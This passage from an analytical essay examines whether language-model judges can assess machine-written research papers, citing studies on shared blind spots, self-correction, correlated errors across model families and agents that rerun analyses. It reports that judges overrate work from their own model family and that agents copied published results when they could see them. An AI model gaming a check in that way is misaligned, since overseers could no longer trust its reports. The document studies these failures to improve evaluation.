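| Two identical judges | 400 | 150 | 73% |

The independent judge removes 105 bad claims at the cost of 80 good ones. The identical judge repeats every verdict and adds nothing.

The value of $f$ could double if the writer checks its drafts before the judge does. Suppose 400 drafts contain bad claims, and models in the family usually detect the fault in 300 of them but usually miss it in the other 100. The judge passes 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, a total of 120 drafts, so $f$ is 30%. If the writer first discards 240 of the drafts with detectable faults, 160 drafts reach the judge. It passes 6 of the 60 with detectable faults and 90 of the 100 with hidden ones, so $f$ rises to 60%.

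The writer's check also improves the submitted papers, though the judge's approval then adds less. If there were also 400 good drafts, 71% of the submitted claims would be good before judging, and 77% of those that passed would be good. The 57% figure applies when half of the submitted claims are still bad, for example because the writer started from weaker ideas or repaired the write-up without abandoning the claim.

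The danger is greatest for a forecaster who learned what the scores mean from human-written papers. In the example, if she were calibrated on those papers, she would assign a probability of 0.73 to claims that pass and 0.22 to claims that fail. Her Brier score on the human-written papers would be 0.187, better than the Predicting Replicability Challenge's target of 0.20. If she used the same probabilities for the machine-written papers, her score would be 0.259, worse than if she had answered 0.5 every time.

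### When every paper sounds confident

Judges may also lose wording as a clue. Herzenstein and colleagues found that replicable studies used more confident and detailed language. If a model writes every paper in that style, the style can't separate good claims from bad ones. The direct loss would be small, since in their data wording added little predictive power beyond the statistics. But a classifier trained on human papers could also overrate every machine-written paper for sounding confident.

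This kind of change has already happened with a different outcome, publication. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints and used word patterns in the abstracts to detect help from a language model. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without such help, but less likely if they were written with it. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

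The detection method is imperfect, and the data end in June 2024, before the arrival of the models that now write whole papers. Publication is also a poor measure of whether a finding will replicate. In human-written papers, promotional language was associated with acceptance, while Herzenstein and colleagues found that words such as "strong" and "important" were associated with failure to replicate.

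### Does a fresh reading help?

A model may catch a mistake on a second reading that it missed while writing. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same errors either in a model's own answer or in a message from the user. Across 14 open models not specially trained for reasoning, the rate of correct final answers was 64.5% lower on average when the error was in the model's own answer. A model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from about 28 in its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves but didn't use it. Reviewing a paper in a new conversation should have a similar benefit, because the model no longer treats the text as its own.

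Tsui had planted those errors, however. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, when those errors were shown to them in a user's message. These are closer to the errors that would remain in a machine-written paper. If a fresh reading caught another tenth of the 300 bad claims in the worked example, the share of good claims would rise only from 57% to 60%.

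Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, also found little benefit from a new conversation alone. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Claude's F1 for finding them was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance.

A more specific prompt can help more. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for steps missing from a chain of reasoning. They found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a list of fault types, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. The errors that every system missed in Litvak's psychology papers were also omissions, so some apparent blind spots may come from vague instructions. However, a missing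 step in a short argument is easier to notice than an unreported measure in a long paper, and a checklist covers only the faults that somebody thought to include.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Checking a completed Sudoku is much faster than solving one. If research were similar, a judge could catch errors it would have made as a writer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this idea with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a judge as the share of correct answers among those it accepted, minus the share among all answers. By that measure, the judge in the worked example gains 23 points on human papers and 7 on papers from its own model family.

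Judges gained most on mathematics and logic puzzles, and less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. A paper can contain both types of problem. A reader can spot a percentage that doesn't match its table using only the paper, but can't tell from the text whether plants raise exam marks. The ease of judging is therefore a better reason to use models to find internal errors than to predict replication.

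The same experiment supports the argument about shared blind spots. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers resembled their own, and the gains from review were smallest when a model judged itself. Self-review gains were close to zero for Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which had already checked their work in 96% and 73% of their answers. They were somewhat larger for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which had done so in only 1 to 2% of theirs. We would expect this if models that check their work while answering have already fixed the errors they can detect.

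### Measuring the bias with random replications

A shared bias does less harm if its size is known. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method that estimates how often a judge passes good and bad items from a small set with trusted labels, then allows for those rates in a larger set. If the judge passes a share $P$ of all claims, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{P-f}{t-f} .$$

In the worked example, the judge passes 70% of the machine-written claims. Someone who assumed the rates for human papers would calculate (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) and conclude that 80% of the claims would replicate. With the correct $f$ of 0.6, the answer is 50%.

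For research claims, the trusted labels have to come from replications, and a team should choose the claims at random. If it replicated only prominent papers, the rates might not apply to the rest. The sample should include claims the judge failed as well as claims it passed, so that the team can estimate how many good claims the judge rejects. About 70 replications of passed claims would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 57%. A new writer or judge could have different blind spots, so the team would have to repeat the exercise when either changed.

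The correction improves calibration but can't show which of the passed claims are bad. If the forecaster in the example learned the new rates and changed her probabilities to 0.57 and 0.33, her Brier score would improve from 0.259 to 0.238. It would not return to 0.187, because the judge still separates good claims from bad ones less well.

The judge's verdicts also do little to reduce the number of replications needed to estimate a base rate. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that if verdicts and outcomes have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ true labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most $n/(1-r^2)$ true labels alone. In the worked example, 100 replications would be worth 134 with the original judge but only 105 with shared blind spots. Dorner and colleagues also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model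 it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### Judges from other families

A judge from another developer seems the obvious way to get an independent opinion. Lu and colleagues did find the largest gains when the judge came from a different family. The strongest models, however, share many errors even across developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

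$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three.

If two judges with this correlation each pass a share $f$ of bad claims, they both pass $f^2+\rho f(1-f)$ of them. The same formula holds for good claims, with $t$ in place of $f$. At the original rates of 80% for good claims and 30% for bad ones, both judges pass 73% of the good claims and 21% of the bad ones. Adding the second judge raises the share of good claims among those that pass from 73% to 78%, whereas an independent second judge would raise it to 88%.

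That calculation may be too pessimistic. Some of the 7 to 9% of answers counted as errors may have been correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong, and accurate judges would all share these apparent errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, in a different task, only 16 to 21% of errors overlapped between Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

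Two judges' errors can be correlated even when few of them overlap. If each judge is wrong on 10% of items, and both are wrong on a fifth of the items that either gets wrong, then both are wrong on 3.3% of all items, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Their error correlation is 0.26, and the second judge would raise 73% to about 83%.

A weaker judge's errors can be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Suppose the second judge is a small model that passes 70% of good claims and 45% of bad ones. Requiring claims to pass both judges would raise the share of good claims to 79% and keep 286 of them. Adding another leading model instead would give about the same share but keep 365. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority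 vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three models from different developers reached 93.3% alone.

Different types of systems can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of model that scores work against a list of criteria.

Song's experiment is closer to reviewing a document for faults. Together, one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The records are also weak evidence because they lack the raw output of the same-model reviews, and Song had to exclude one set whose origin was uncertain.

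### Hiding the style

An editor could reduce self-preference by removing the writer's name and having one program rewrite every paper in the same plain style. Alternatively, the editor could give the judge only a table of the design, sample size and results. Removing the name takes little effort and is worth doing, since labels alone changed model judges' scores in earlier experiments.

Removing style makes more sense for some papers than for others. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined corrections for judges' preference for longer texts. Correcting for length helped when length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of news summaries where people also rated longer summaries higher, it reduced the share of the best summaries recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. By the same reasoning, removing style would lose a little real information from human-written papers, but should lose almost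 none when a model has given all the papers the same style.

The rewriting program might smooth over an inconsistency that a judge would have noticed, or give every paper the style of its own model family. Even perfect rewriting addresses only a preference for familiar text. A judge that doesn't recognise that a morning exam and an afternoon exam aren't comparable will miss the problem in any style.

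### Rerunning the analysis

An agent that reruns an analysis has to get its answer from the data, so persuasive writing matters less. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* is the largest test of this approach. For each of 180 studies from the SCORE programme, Holtdirk and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, one claim and a dataset, but not the original code. The agent analysed each study five times and produced no usable effect size for 11 of them. For the other 169, it reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 80% of cases, and its average effect size estimate was within 0.05 of the original Cohen's $d$ in 24%.

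Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. In this subset, the agent reached the original conclusion for 95% of studies and recovered 40% of the effect sizes, compared with 83% and 28% for the humans. The humans were free to choose their own defensible methods, while the agent may have followed the paper more closely, so its higher rates don't show that it was the better analyst. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the original effect sizes but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses. If a published result depends on one questionable choice, an agent that makes the same choice will confirm it.

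Hiding the published results makes the check more independent. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the data, a description of the methods and empty results tables. In preliminary tests, agents that could see the results had often copied them. With the results hidden, the three best agents matched the sign of 85 to 91% of the published coefficients. But all 48 papers had already passed a human reproducibility check, so the test can't show how well the agents would identify a paper that fails one.

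Rerunning an analysis on the original data tests reproducibility, not replication, so it rarely exposes a lucky result. In the worked example, suppose 90% of the good claims and 85% of the bad claims that pass the judge are reproducible. Discarding the claims that can't be reproduced raises the share of good claims only from 73% to 74%. Some of Holtdirk and colleagues' studies were an exception. Their original data were missing, so the agent analysed data from a replication, and it recovered fewer of the original effect sizes than it did for the other studies.

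If the data are genuine, a rerun can catch numbers that a model invented. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* that it can't catch fabricated data. They also cite an experiment in which AI-led teams did substantially worse than others at finding coding and data errors. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors could try many analyses until one passes the automated check.

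Agents can also analyse new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) contains 39 claims that human teams had tested for SCORE, of which 20 had met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 had not. In the main test, agents received the replication data and the human team's code, translated the code into Python where necessary, ran it and decided whether the claim had met the criteria.

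| Model | Agreement with the human outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% |
| o3 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |

Answering "criteria met" every time would have been right for 51% of the claims. With 39 claims, the margin of error for GPT-5 is about 13 points. The agents had the new data, so these figures don't measure forecasting. GPT-5 still disagreed with the human team on nine of the 39 claims, partly because agents sometimes changed an analysis while translating it. The newest model in the published comparison is GPT-5, from 2025. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), a test of how agents handle alternative analyses of the same data will follow.

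Finding new data was much harder than analysing it. When agents had to search the web for the sources the human teams had used, no agent found all of them for more than 16% of the claims. That part of the test covered only observational studies, where suitable data may already exist online. For a new experiment, someone still has to recruit participants.
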